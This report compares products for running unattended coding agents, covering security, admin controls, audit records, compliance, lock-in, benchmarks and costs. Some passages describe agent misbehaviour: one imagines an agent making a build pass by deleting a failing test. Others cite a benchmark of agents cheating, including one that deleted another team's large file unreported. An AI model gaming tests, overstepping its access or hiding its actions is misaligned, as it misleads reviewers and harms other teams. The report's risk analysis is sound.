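Prompt injection and overstepping depend mainly on the model, the task and the checks in the harness, so moving the same agent to a company's own servers doesn't make them less likely. The risk of stolen credentials depends on whether a key is inside the sandbox, and a company can mistakenly put one there as easily on its own machines as on Anthropic's.

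The damage from a compromised control plane depends on where it runs. With the hosted products, an intruder at Anthropic could affect many customers at once, but Anthropic has staff to detect and stop the attack. With Coder Agents or the November version of Managed Agents, a break-in would normally affect one company, which has to detect it and respond by itself.

Of the products a company can buy today, Coder Agents allows the tightest containment, because its workspaces can run with no outside connection. A company gets that protection only if it writes a strict template, blocks agents from using other templates and gives the build job an account with few permissions. A small team that would leave its network rules open is probably safer with a scheduled task on Anthropic's servers, which can reach only a limited list of hosts from the first run.

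## Who can set the rules, see the records and meet compliance duties?

An agent's limits hold only if its users can't quietly change them. After a bad fix, a company must also be able to find out what the agent did and who started it. Of the three products, Coder Agents gives central administrators the most control. With Claude Code's scheduled tasks, the employee who creates the task makes most of the decisions, and with Managed Agents, the developer who writes the program around the agent does.

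### What an administrator can control

| Control | Claude Code scheduled tasks | Managed Agents, hosted | Coder Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching it off | One switch for the whole organisation | On by default for every API account; the company decides who gets a key | Disable the models, or restrict access by role with a Premium licence |
| Models | The task's creator picks one | The developer sets one for each agent | Users pick from an administrator's list |
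| Tools | The creator's own connectors | The developer lists them | Administrators register outside MCP servers and choose which of their tools to allow |
| Spending | The creator's subscription; an administrator decides whether runs can continue on paid credits | An optional cap for each session | A monthly budget for each user, with a licence that includes AI Gateway |
| Stopping a run | The creator opens the run's session and steps in | The developer's program sends an interrupt | A user or program interrupts the chat |

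Owners of a Claude Team or Enterprise organisation control whether its employees can use scheduled tasks. When an Owner turns the feature off, existing tasks stop running and employees can't create new ones. An Enterprise organisation with custom roles can instead limit the feature to certain roles. Anthropic doesn't say whether turning it off also ends a run already under way, so in an emergency a team should also cut off the run's GitHub access.

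Employees make most of the choices that determine what a task can reach. Anthropic includes all of an employee's connectors in a new task by default, and Claude can use them to write data as well as read it. Only an Owner can change the network rules of an environment shared across the organisation, but employees can create their own environments with unrestricted internet access. The default list of allowed hosts therefore protects a company more from carelessness than from an employee who deliberately bypasses it.

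Coder applies administrators' settings on its server, where the agent loop also runs, so programmers have no local configuration to edit. Coder says a setting that users can change is only a preference and doesn't count as a policy. Administrators of the whole installation choose the model providers, and each organisation's administrators choose its models and MCP servers. They can make an MCP server compulsory in every chat or let users turn it on or off. Administrators can also loosen these rules, for example by letting users supply their own model keys.

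Coder's budgets limit each user's monthly spending on models. According to Coder's *Spend management*, AI Gateway checks the user's total before forwarding each request. If the user has reached the budget, AI Gateway rejects the request and the chat shows an error. Users can still go slightly over budget, because Coder records a request's cost only after the model replies.

If the build server uses a programmer's token, the programmer's daytime chats and the nightly repair job draw on the same budget. If the programmer uses it up by the 25th, the build has no agent until the budget resets. Running the job under a service account with its own budget avoids this.

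Version 2.37 also removed Coder's earlier spending limits for agents without converting them into budgets. Customers who upgraded and haven't set budgets have no cap on what their agents spend on models.

### Whose name is on the change

Suppose Maria, a programmer, creates a scheduled task to repair the nightly build. The task belongs to her Claude account. She can't share it with teammates, and its runs count towards her usage. When Claude pushes a fix, the commit and pull request carry her GitHub name, and any Slack messages the task posts also appear under her name.

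GitHub's record therefore shows whose access the agent used, but not that an agent wrote the change. The branch name usually begins with claude/, which is a clue, but Maria's prompt can change that. The build server starts a run in her name whenever it sends the task's token, and anyone who copied the token could do the same. If Maria leaves the company, the nightly repair will depend on an account the company will want to close.

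Using a person's name does have one advantage. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if the repository requires an approving review, someone other than Maria has to review the fix. If the agent has its own GitHub account, Maria could write the prompt and then approve the result herself, so a company that gives an agent its own account should require approval from someone who doesn't control the task.

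Managed Agents doesn't tie a session to an employee in this way. The agent uses whatever GitHub token the developer's program supplies, so the developer can give it an account with an obvious name, such as "build-repair". The program has to record which person or system requested each session, because a shared API key doesn't identify them. In the November version, employees can sign in with their company accounts, which should make it easier to trace a request to a person.

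Coder ties each chat to a Coder user. With a service account, Coder's records show that the request came from a machine. But the name on GitHub depends on the git login in the workspace, so the platform team also has to give the service account its own git login. Otherwise, Coder and GitHub could show different names for the same change.

The company has to decide in advance who is responsible for bad changes from each unattended job, because none of these names determines that and no product assigns it. Suppose the agent makes the build pass by deleting the failing test, and a reviewer merges the fix. Maria wrote a prompt that didn't forbid this, the reviewer missed the deletion, and the platform team gave the agent its access.

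It can at least make the investigation easier. If the build server stores a scheduled task's session link with the build record, an investigator can get from the bad commit to the transcript, though Maria may have to open it.

### What the records contain and how long they last

Pogorelec reports that customers can export the Managed Agents session log over OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending activity records to monitoring systems. Security teams can then see an agent's activity in the tools they already use. For instance, they could set an alert for an agent that reads a password file and then contacts an unfamiliar host.

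The export is in beta, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Once Anthropic delivers the records, the monitoring service's rules on access and retention apply. A company that deletes a session at Anthropic therefore has to delete the exported copy separately.

Developers can also read a session in Anthropic's web console. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング*, an early Japanese-language guide to tracing sessions, describes a timeline of events with each one's content, time and token count. Only developers and administrators can open the timeline, so a compliance officer would need one of those roles or an exported copy.

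Anthropic keeps the transcripts of hosted sessions until the customer deletes them. This helps someone investigating a fault six months later, but a company with a 90-day retention limit has to write its own deletion job. This is also true of the November version.

The record of a scheduled task is easier to lose, because Maria can delete the session of any run from her task, including one that made a bad change in her name. Anthropic keeps the activity feed in its Compliance API for six years. The API also provides session transcripts, but Anthropic's description of them covers local sessions and the cloud sessions of two other products, Cowork and Claude Tag, and doesn't mention scheduled tasks. A company that needs a record its employees can't delete should ask Anthropic whether the API keeps one for scheduled tasks before relying on those tasks.

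Coder divides the record into three parts, all on the customer's infrastructure:

- The audit log shows who changed the models, MCP servers or system instructions.
- The chat holds the messages and tool calls of one run.
- AI Gateway holds data on each model request, including the number of tokens.

In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) described Coder's AI Bridge, which gave platform teams a single view of prompts, token use and model activity. AI Gateway now appears to provide that view.

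Coder's default retention periods are short for an audit. AI Gateway keeps its data for 60 days by default, after which Coder can no longer report what an old chat cost. Coder can also delete archived chats after a set period, 30 days by default. If a bank finds in December that an agent introduced a flaw in August, the gateway's data on that run will be gone unless an administrator chose a longer period. The chat itself may survive if nobody archived it.

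With Coder Agents or the November version of Managed Agents, a company hosts its own records, so one of its database administrators could delete or change a session. Copying the records to a separate system that the platform team can't edit would make them more convincing to an auditor.

### Zero data retention and health data

Hosted Managed Agents can't run under zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic has to store each session so that the agent can resume it later. This changes if the customer hosts the whole service, but not if it hosts only the sandbox.

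The health-data law HIPAA can apply to a build agent if, for example, a test prints a real patient's record into the log. An American hospital needs a signed agreement with any supplier that handles such data on its behalf.

| Way of running Claude | ZDR | Anthropic's HIPAA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted or with self-hosted sandboxes | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Eligible under "Legacy ZDR" | Not eligible |
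| Claude Code, self-hosted environments | Unavailable to organisations with ZDR | Unavailable to organisations with the HIPAA configuration |
| Coder Agents, calling Anthropic's API | Ordinary model requests are eligible | Ordinary model requests are eligible |

Legacy ZDR is the older of Anthropic's two ZDR arrangements for its API. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and doesn't offer them under Legacy ZDR without express authorisation. A company can switch on 30-day retention for a single workspace (a subdivision of its Anthropic account) and use Fable there, in which case Anthropic keeps that agent's prompts and outputs for the 30 days.

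The newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines ZDR with these models for eligible organisations, but Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents service doesn't run sessions under it, and the exception for the self-hosted version mentions only Legacy ZDR. A company that wants to host Managed Agents itself, keep ZDR and use Claude Fable 5.2 should get Anthropic's written confirmation that it can do all three together.

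Coder Agents may offer an easier route, because ordinary requests to Anthropic's API qualify under both arrangements. It still falls under the 30-day rule under Legacy ZDR, because the rule applies to the model, not the harness that calls it. The rule also applies on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, but the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

ZDR has exceptions that a company could easily miss. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires it, and may keep prompts and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. ZDR also doesn't cover some tools. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code by default, in containers whose data Anthropic can keep for up to 30 days. The API generally doesn't block requests that use tools outside ZDR, so a successful search doesn't prove that ZDR covered it.

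Anthropic excludes Managed Agents from HIPAA coverage even when the customer hosts it. A hospital that ran the November server with Claude on Bedrock would also have to check Amazon's agreement, because Amazon processes the data. Anthropic doesn't say in its documentation that this combination is acceptable, so a hospital shouldn't assume it is.

Anthropic can include Claude Code in an Enterprise customer's HIPAA agreement, but only in "local mode", so the agreement doesn't cover an overnight task running in Anthropic's cloud.

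With Coder Agents, the hospital stores the chats itself and needs an agreement only with the model's provider, or with nobody if it hosts the model. If it uses Anthropic's API, it should first test the whole job with invented data. The API rejects most requests that use a feature the HIPAA agreement doesn't cover, so a run would fail if Coder's harness used one.

### Does DORA require self-hosting?

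Coder names DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, among the reasons a company might need a fully self-hosted agent. In September, Coder wrote that such a law, a company's own security rules or its need for an air-gapped network "can place tighter constraints" on using outside cloud services. Coder doesn't quite claim that DORA requires self-hosting, but it lists the law next to a company's own rules, and a reader could take both for legal duties.

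DORA has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Articles 28 to 30 set out how a firm must manage its technology suppliers. The firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and each contract must state the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data. The firm remains fully responsible for following the law, whatever it outsources. DORA doesn't ban outside technology services or require firms to run software on their own servers.

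The duties are heavier when a service supports a "critical or important" function. The firm then needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business. It must also consider whether it depends too much on one supplier. A bank would have to decide whether an agent that repairs its payment software supports such a function. An agent that tidies an internal tool's documentation probably doesn't.

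A bank could therefore use a hosted agent if the contract meets DORA's requirements. If Anthropic wouldn't agree to the audit rights, or the bank couldn't write a workable exit plan, self-hosting might be the practical way to comply. The obstacle would then be the particular contract, which the bank could ask Anthropic to change.

Self-hosting doesn't remove outside suppliers either. A bank that runs Coder Agents with Claude on Bedrock still sends its code to an outside service and depends on Coder for updates and support. If it hosted its own model too, it would have fewer outside services to assess. The bank also has to know where the model runs, which it controls by choosing a cloud region or, on Anthropic's own API, a processing location.

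Many banks will have stricter rules of their own, such as a ban on sending payment code to any outside company. That may be sensible, and it would rule out every product here except Coder Agents with a self-hosted model. But a bank's management can change its policy or grant an exception, which it can't do with a law. If someone says DORA rules out a hosted agent, it helps to ask which article does so.

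Vonk advises public bodies to record in their data protection impact assessment, or in a formal design decision, that the agent runs in-house but the model doesn't. Vonk warns that people will otherwise read "inside the perimeter" as a promise about both.

### Which duties pass to the customer

Even a company that hosts only the sandbox takes on several jobs that Anthropic can't do. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox image, so it can't tell if someone has tampered with the software inside. It can notice unusual use of the worker's key but can't know that the key has leaked, so the customer has to spot the leak and revoke the key. The revocation takes effect on the worker's next call.

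The customer is also responsible for deleting any copies of conversation text and tool results that the worker keeps as they pass through it. Those copies stay on the customer's machines, where Anthropic's retention rules don't apply, so a company could delete a session at Anthropic and still have most of it in the worker's log files.

With both the November version and Coder, the customer also secures the server and the database, installs updates and watches for unusual use. KIberblick points out that Anthropic does all of this in the hosted service. If the reported eight-hour condition on the November version is real, somebody must also be available outside office hours.

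These duties can all apply to a single request to erase personal data. Suppose a test log contains a customer's name and address, and the customer asks the company to erase them. If Anthropic hosted the session, the company has to delete the transcript at Anthropic and any copy it exported. If the company hosted the session itself, it has to search the session database, the worker's logs, the monitoring system and the backups of all three, and it can't ask Anthropic or Coder to do the searching.

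## Does a choice of models prevent lock-in?

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier, including the work a company would have to redo and the records it would lose. A choice of models makes it easier to leave a model provider, but helps much less when a company wants to replace the product that runs its agents.

An unattended agent can tie a company to a supplier in four ways:

- The model: the team has written and tested its prompts with one model, and another may respond to them differently.
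- The harness and its API: the company's programs start runs and read results in one product's format.
- Stored sessions and memory: one product holds the history of past runs and the notes the agent has saved.
- Workflows: staff have built schedules, triggers, tool connections and access rules around the agent.

### What a team would have to rebuild

If the team behind the nightly repair job changed products, it would keep the fixes, because those are in its git repository. The rest depends on the product:

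| | Managed Agents, hosted | Claude Code scheduled tasks | Coder Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models available without leaving | Claude | Claude | Any that an administrator connects |
| Harness and API | Replace the agent loop; rewrite the program that starts sessions | Replace Claude Code; change the build server's request | Replace Coder's agent; change the build server's request |
| Sessions and memory | Copy them from Anthropic | Save transcripts from each owner's account | Already in the customer's database, in Coder's format |
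| Workflows | Schedules, vaults, connections to tools | Each employee's prompts, triggers and connectors | Templates, skills, tool settings, budgets |

Anthropic's *Migration* guide lists the code that developers can delete when they move from their own agent loop to Managed Agents. A team leaving Managed Agents would have to write that code itself. Its program would have to keep the conversation history, send it to the model on every turn, run the tool calls, supply a sandbox and decide when the work is finished.

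Anthropic's simplified Python example of the loop takes fewer than 30 lines, but it has no durable log, crash recovery or credential store. In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes such infrastructure as "months" of work. A team could shorten the job by adopting another ready-made harness. One option is Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a library that runs the agent loop on the customer's own machines, but the team would still depend on Anthropic's harness.

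Some parts of a Managed Agents setup are easy to move to another platform. The system prompt is plain text, and other agents can connect to the same MCP servers. The team also keeps the code behind any custom tools, because its own program runs them. Amit Naik of the data-connector company CData notes in *Anthropic's Bet on the Meta-Harness* (2026) that Anthropic's command-line program can sync agents, skills, environments and deployments with text files in a repository. A team that does this has a readable copy of its settings.

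Those files would help even a customer who stays with Anthropic, because existing agents and sessions can't move from the hosted service to the self-hosted version, according to KIberblick. A choice of models wouldn't help with this move, since the model and supplier stay the same.

Naik worries most about stored history. An agent that has repaired builds for a year may have useful notes on unreliable tests and failed fixes. Naik argued in April that this material could become more valuable than the prompt, and that customers should be able to copy it continuously into their own systems. Anthropic has since partly met this need with its beta export of activity records and the self-hosted version. But an exported session is mainly useful for reading, and another company's harness probably couldn't resume work from it.

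Scheduled tasks need the least new code, but collecting their prompts could take surprisingly long. Each task belongs to one employee's account, so a company with 40 tasks may have to ask many people for their prompts. The prompts may also need editing if they refer to the "routine-fire-payload" block, which only Anthropic's service adds.

With Coder Agents, the history is in the company's own database, so Coder can't withhold it. The platform team can also reuse the parts of its Terraform templates that describe machines and networks, but not those that connect a workspace to Coder. Skills and AGENTS.md files are plain text. Budgets, access rules and lists of permitted tools are Coder settings, so the team would have to recreate them elsewhere.

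### What Coder's separation of agent and model achieves

When it released the beta in May, Coder argued that most agent tools tie customers to one provider's ecosystem, "creating deeper lock-in as workflows grow". It said that programmers start by trying different tools, each linked to a particular model, and their employer ends up supporting several unconnected ways of working. To avoid this, Coder uses the same agent, workspaces and rules with every model.

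Coder Agents does make it easier to change models. If OpenAI releases a model that repairs builds better than Claude does, an administrator can connect it in Coder's dashboard. The templates and budgets stay the same, and the build server sends the same kind of request. A Managed Agents customer would have to leave the product to make the same change.

OpenAI also offers a choice of models. Vaughan (2026), in *Coder Agents vs Codex CLI*, notes that OpenAI's Codex can use Amazon Bedrock, models on the customer's own machine and other services, although OpenAI has designed several Codex features around its own models. Vaughan expects Coder and OpenAI to converge on agents that work with many providers.

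But a company that makes Coder's agent its standard depends on Coder. When Coder disabled Coder Tasks in September, it affected customers who had built on Tasks even if they were happy with their model.

Coder's open-source Community edition limits this dependence because it includes the agent. If Coder raised its prices or shut down, a company could keep running the software it already had, which customers of a hosted service can't do, but it would have to arrange its own security fixes.

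However, the Community edition doesn't fully replace the paid product. Coder charges for running more than five agents at once and for limiting which members have access, and a large bank would probably want both. A small team could therefore fall back on the free edition more easily than the large, regulated customers Coder targets.

A company that also keeps its templates suitable for Claude Code or Codex can replace the harness without rebuilding its development environments.

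### Does a harness work better with its maker's model?

If Claude worked much better in Anthropic's harness than in anyone else's, having a choice of models would mean getting worse results from Claude. Anthropic makes a version of this argument. It describes Managed Agents as "purpose-built for Claude". At launch it reported a test of generating structured files, in which Claude's success rate was up to 10 points higher with the service than in an ordinary prompting loop. The hardest problems improved most.

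This is weak evidence for choosing Managed Agents over Coder Agents. Anthropic ran the test itself, "up to" gives the best result, not the average, and generating structured files is different from repairing a build. The baseline was also a simple loop, not another company's finished harness. The announcement gives the figure after describing a feature that lets Claude check its own work against set criteria and try again. If the test used that feature, some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

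A model and agent designed for each other could still plausibly do better. Vaughan explains that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 Codex models on the specific format Codex uses to change files. Coder's agent has to work with models that may have been trained with other tools, and in May Vaughan considered the agent's quality the main open question about the product.

Several research groups tested the idea in 2026 by running the same model in several harnesses. In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects.

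Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, these reruns changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in other coding agents as in Claude Code, even though it was the model most likely to benefit from Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three Claude Code runs, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 391 tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual results when Liu and Han used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

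Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found a similar result on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's own agent library and 50.0% with a neutral harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's library and 54.4% with the neutral harness. The test was too small to exclude a difference of several points in either direction. With Claude, Anthropic's library did worse than the neutral harness on tasks from code repositories and much better on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed that split only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

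Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Freehand*, arguing that elaborate harnesses now hold strong models back. Their harness has a prompt of about 200 words and gives the model a command line, control over its own memory and a "meter" to read. It beat Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI in all 11 settings they tried, by 5.1 points on average. An independent test would be useful, because they designed Freehand themselves and Liu and Han's study found no consistent advantage for the minimal harness.

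Anthropic partly agrees. *Agent Harness Design* (2026) repeats the company's warning that harnesses go out of date as Claude improves. By this reasoning, a customer pays Anthropic to keep revising the harness, so the benefit of tuning lasts only as long as the revisions continue.

The harness matters more with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that Liu and Han ran on their own servers, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points below that of the other two harnesses. This was probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached its length limit, but OpenCode didn't. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

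The harness also seems to matter more when the model is weaker or can process only a little text at once. Zeng and colleagues found that the vendors' own harnesses beat Freehand with less capable models. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time, which is very little for a coding agent. Shortening old tool results and responding when the agent got stuck raised solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same settings also helped three other models.

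A model's maker doesn't always provide the best harness for it. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 12 configurations. Kimi K3 passed 66.7% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex, 63.3% in Claude Code and 56.7% in Moonshot's own Kimi Code. There were only 30 tasks per configuration, so Codex's lead over Kimi Code was three tasks.

Harnesses with similar success rates can also fail in different ways, which matters for overnight runs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared two models in three open-source harnesses and found that each harness tended to fail in its own way with both models. For example, OpenCode runs often sat idle until they timed out, while OpenHands runs often reached their turn limit. A team that changes harness should therefore check its timeouts and alerts as well as the quality of the fixes.

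These results give little reason to expect a strong model to do much worse outside its vendor's harness. But none of the tests included Coder's harness or the hosted Managed Agents service, so they don't show that Coder's harness is equally good. A team could settle the question for its own work by running both products at least twice on each of a few dozen old build failures with known fixes.

### How the agent's behaviour changes with the model

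Adding a model to Coder's dashboard is quick, but the nightly job may behave differently on the new model, even with the same prompt, permissions and tools. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, measures one such difference, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan ran each variant of the scenarios five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, which a build agent could easily face, Gray Swan asked an agent to free some space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

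| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates vary widely among models from the same provider. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so a Managed Agents customer who changes only the version of Claude may also get a noticeably different agent.

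The exact figures are uncertain because the test has so few scenarios. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank it against its closest rivals. But the difference between 4% and 60% is much too large to be explained by the small number of scenarios. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The scenarios aren't a sample of any company's real work, so a rate of 4.1% doesn't mean a model will cheat on one build repair in 25.

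A model that does well on one kind of safety test can do poorly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection but cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. A company that lets programmers choose freely from a long list of models would need to test each one for the risks that matter to the company. For unattended jobs, the company would be safer naming one tested model in the build server's request and treating any change of model like a code change.

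### When a provider replaces a model or goes down

Customers don't always choose when to change models. DeepSeek replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash in 2026, and Liu and Han tested both. OpenCode solved 19 of the 45 hard tasks with the old model, the fewest of the three harnesses, and 27 in each of two runs with the new one, the most of the three. OpenCode had only one run with the old model, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a team that had picked its harness by testing the old model would have had reason to test again.

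An outage can also cut customers off temporarily. Naik pointed to a series of Anthropic incidents in early April 2026 that affected Claude Code, sign-in and model error rates, among other things. CData sells connectors that work with many agents, so it benefits if customers avoid relying on one supplier. But the reasoning is sound, because if Anthropic's service fails, a customer of hosted Managed Agents may lose access to the harness and stored sessions as well as the model.

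Coder Agents' control plane keeps running when Anthropic's API fails. An administrator can send the next build failure to another provider, but only if the company already has an account there and has tested the other model on this job. If the outage happens at night, someone also has to notice it, unless the team's own script tries a second model. The fallback that Coder documents is for models an administrator has disabled, not for provider outages.

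A company with the November version of Managed Agents has the narrower option of switching from Anthropic's own API to Claude on another company's cloud. That would help during an outage at Anthropic, but not if the company had to stop using Claude.

### Models for an air-gapped network

An air-gapped site that runs its own model usually chooses an open-weight one, whose developer lets others download the trained network. This gives a company the firmest protection against losing its provider, because nobody else can switch off the copy on its servers. But it has fewer models to choose from, since the strongest commercial ones can't be downloaded.

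How much quality it gives up depends on the model and the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, compared models on 642 tasks from real software projects, after repairing or removing many faulty ones from an earlier version of the test. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, the gap was wider:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
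| Kimi K3, open-weight | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | 95.6% | 84.3% |

On the full set, Kimi K3 was less than 2 points behind Opus 5 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the test has become too easy to show much difference between the best models. On the hard tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 and Opus 5 solved 50. The two ran in different harnesses, which may explain a little of the gap.

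The site's hardware can narrow the choice further. A company with only a few suitable processors may have to run a smaller model, such as Qwen3.8-27B. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen solved between 70% and 79%, depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95%. On the hardest tasks, Qwen solved fewer than half as many as Opus in most runs.

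The harness may also matter more with smaller models, since the largest effects in these tests came from less capable models or tight memory limits. Even if Coder's agent works well with Claude, it may not suit the model an air-gapped company runs. Further training on the company's own records may also tie the model to one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

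The open-weight models also did worse in Gray Swan's tests. Faisal reports cheating in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs for the four models tested, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as their developers. An air-gapped network would stop such an agent from sending code outside, but not from deleting a shared file or removing a failing test. The company would need to keep the agent's permissions narrow and check its fixes at least as carefully as a commercial model's.

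## What does each cost in money and staff?

For a job like the failed build, the model costs far more than Anthropic's fee for running the agent. The engineers who maintain a self-hosted system can cost more than both.

### What the vendors charge

Anthropic launched Managed Agents at $0.08 per session-hour, plus the usual price of the model's tokens. The hourly rate is the same in *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's formal price list from the end of August, and on its current *Pricing* page. Anthropic charges the hourly rate only while a session is running, so time spent waiting overnight for someone to approve a pull request adds nothing to the fee.

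The price page has no separate rate for self-hosted sandboxes. According to mythos.one, a personal notes site, the $0.08 fee still applies to them. This is plausible because Anthropic still runs the agent loop, but a company should confirm it before setting a budget, since the fee would be added to the cost of its own machines. Anthropic gives prices for the fully self-hosted version only through its account teams.

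Anthropic's pricing page lists no rate for scheduled tasks, which count against the subscription allowance of the person who created them. A team would have to run a task to find out how much of the allowance it uses.

Coder's *Pricing* lists three plans. Community is free, Premium is billed per user per year at a price Coder doesn't publish, and AI Premium has a custom price. Only AI Premium removes the limit of five concurrent agents.

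### Forty failed builds a day

Suppose a company has 40 failed builds a day, and an agent takes 15 minutes to repair each one. The repairs use ten session-hours a day, so Anthropic's runtime fee is $0.80 a day.

The token bill depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The session costs $0.58, including $0.08 for runtime.

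But 50,000 input tokens is very little for an hour of coding, because the customer pays for the whole conversation again with every model call. A more cautious estimate would assume that each repair takes 30 calls, the conversation grows steadily from 10,000 to 70,000 tokens, and the model writes 15,000 tokens in total. Each repair then uses about 1.2 million input tokens, but only 70,000 are new. Anthropic can read the rest from a cache and charge much less for them.

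With Opus 5.5, one repair would cost about $0.90:

- **New input:** 70,000 tokens at $5 per million, the price for text that Anthropic also saves in the cache, cost $0.35.
- **Repeated input:** 1.13 million tokens at $0.20 per million cost about $0.23.
- **Output:** 15,000 tokens at $20 per million cost $0.30.
- **Runtime:** a quarter of an hour costs $0.02.

Forty repairs would cost nearly $36 a day, and the runtime fee would be about 2% of that. Other Claude models change the total a great deal, even if they need the same number of steps:

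| Model | Tokens per day | Runtime per day | Runtime's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $61.04 | $0.80 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $35.04 | $0.80 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $17.52 | $0.80 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.10 | $0.80 | 42% |

The runtime fee matters only with Haiku, which Anthropic recommends for simple tasks. If Haiku fixed fewer builds, programmers would have to fix the rest, and a few minutes of their time would cost more than the tokens saved.

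Caching affects the cost much more than the runtime fee does. Without it, each repair with Opus 5.5 would use $5.10 of tokens, or $204 a day for all forty repairs. Anthropic's cheaper type of cache lasts only five minutes. If the agent runs a ten-minute test suite, the cache may expire before the next model call, and the customer pays the higher price for the whole conversation again. For a 40,000-token conversation, this adds about $0.19, more than nine times the repair's runtime fee.

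At the same rates, a Coder agent that got stuck and reached the default limit of 1,200 model responses would use about $40 of tokens, more than all forty normal repairs combined. This assumes that Coder's harness kept the conversation at around 70,000 tokens by summarising it.

Anthropic's half-price rate for batches of non-urgent requests doesn't apply to Managed Agents, even for overnight work. Keeping inference in the United States adds 10% to the token price. Claude models since version 4.7 divide the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones, so uncached input text costs slightly more with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, even though Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and Opus 4.6 costs $5.

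### What a Coder deployment adds

Coder Agents avoids Anthropic's runtime fee, which saves $0.80 a day in this example. The token bill should be similar if Coder's agent uses the same Claude model, takes about as many steps and uses the cache equally well. In August, Anthropic listed the same standard prices for Claude Opus 5 on its own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google charge 10% more to keep inference in a chosen region.

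A Coder customer can save more by switching to another company's cheaper model, provided it repairs builds well enough. Hosting a model is harder to justify on cost for this job alone, because the agents work only ten hours a day in total but the company pays for the processors all day. A server that could run one of the strongest open-weight models would probably cost more than $35 a day.

AWS Marketplace's *Coder Premium* lists the only public price in these sources for a paid Coder licence, $50,000 for 12 months plus usage charges that depend on the contract. The listing doesn't say how many users this covers, and customers can ask for a custom quote, so $50,000 may not be what most of them pay. The Premium licence doesn't remove the five-agent limit.

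That limit might not affect the failed builds. Five agents can complete 20 repairs of 15 minutes each in an hour, so the free Community edition could handle 40 failed builds a day unless many broke at once or programmers were using the same agents. But Community lacks audit logging, prebuilt workspaces and a way to keep the service running if a server fails. Coder recommends it for teams of up to about 50 people.

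The company also pays for the machines. If a workspace costs $0.40 an hour, ten hours of repairs a day cost $4. If each of the forty workspaces stays on for an hour after its repair, they run for 50 hours in total and cost $20 a day. The timer that stops idle workspaces therefore affects the bill far more than Anthropic's runtime fee would.

With these assumptions, the yearly costs before staff are:

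| Cost | Managed Agents, hosted | Coder Agents with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | About $12,800 | About $12,800 |
| Runtime fee | $292 | None |
| Licence | None | Nothing for Community; $50,000 listed for Premium, plus usage |
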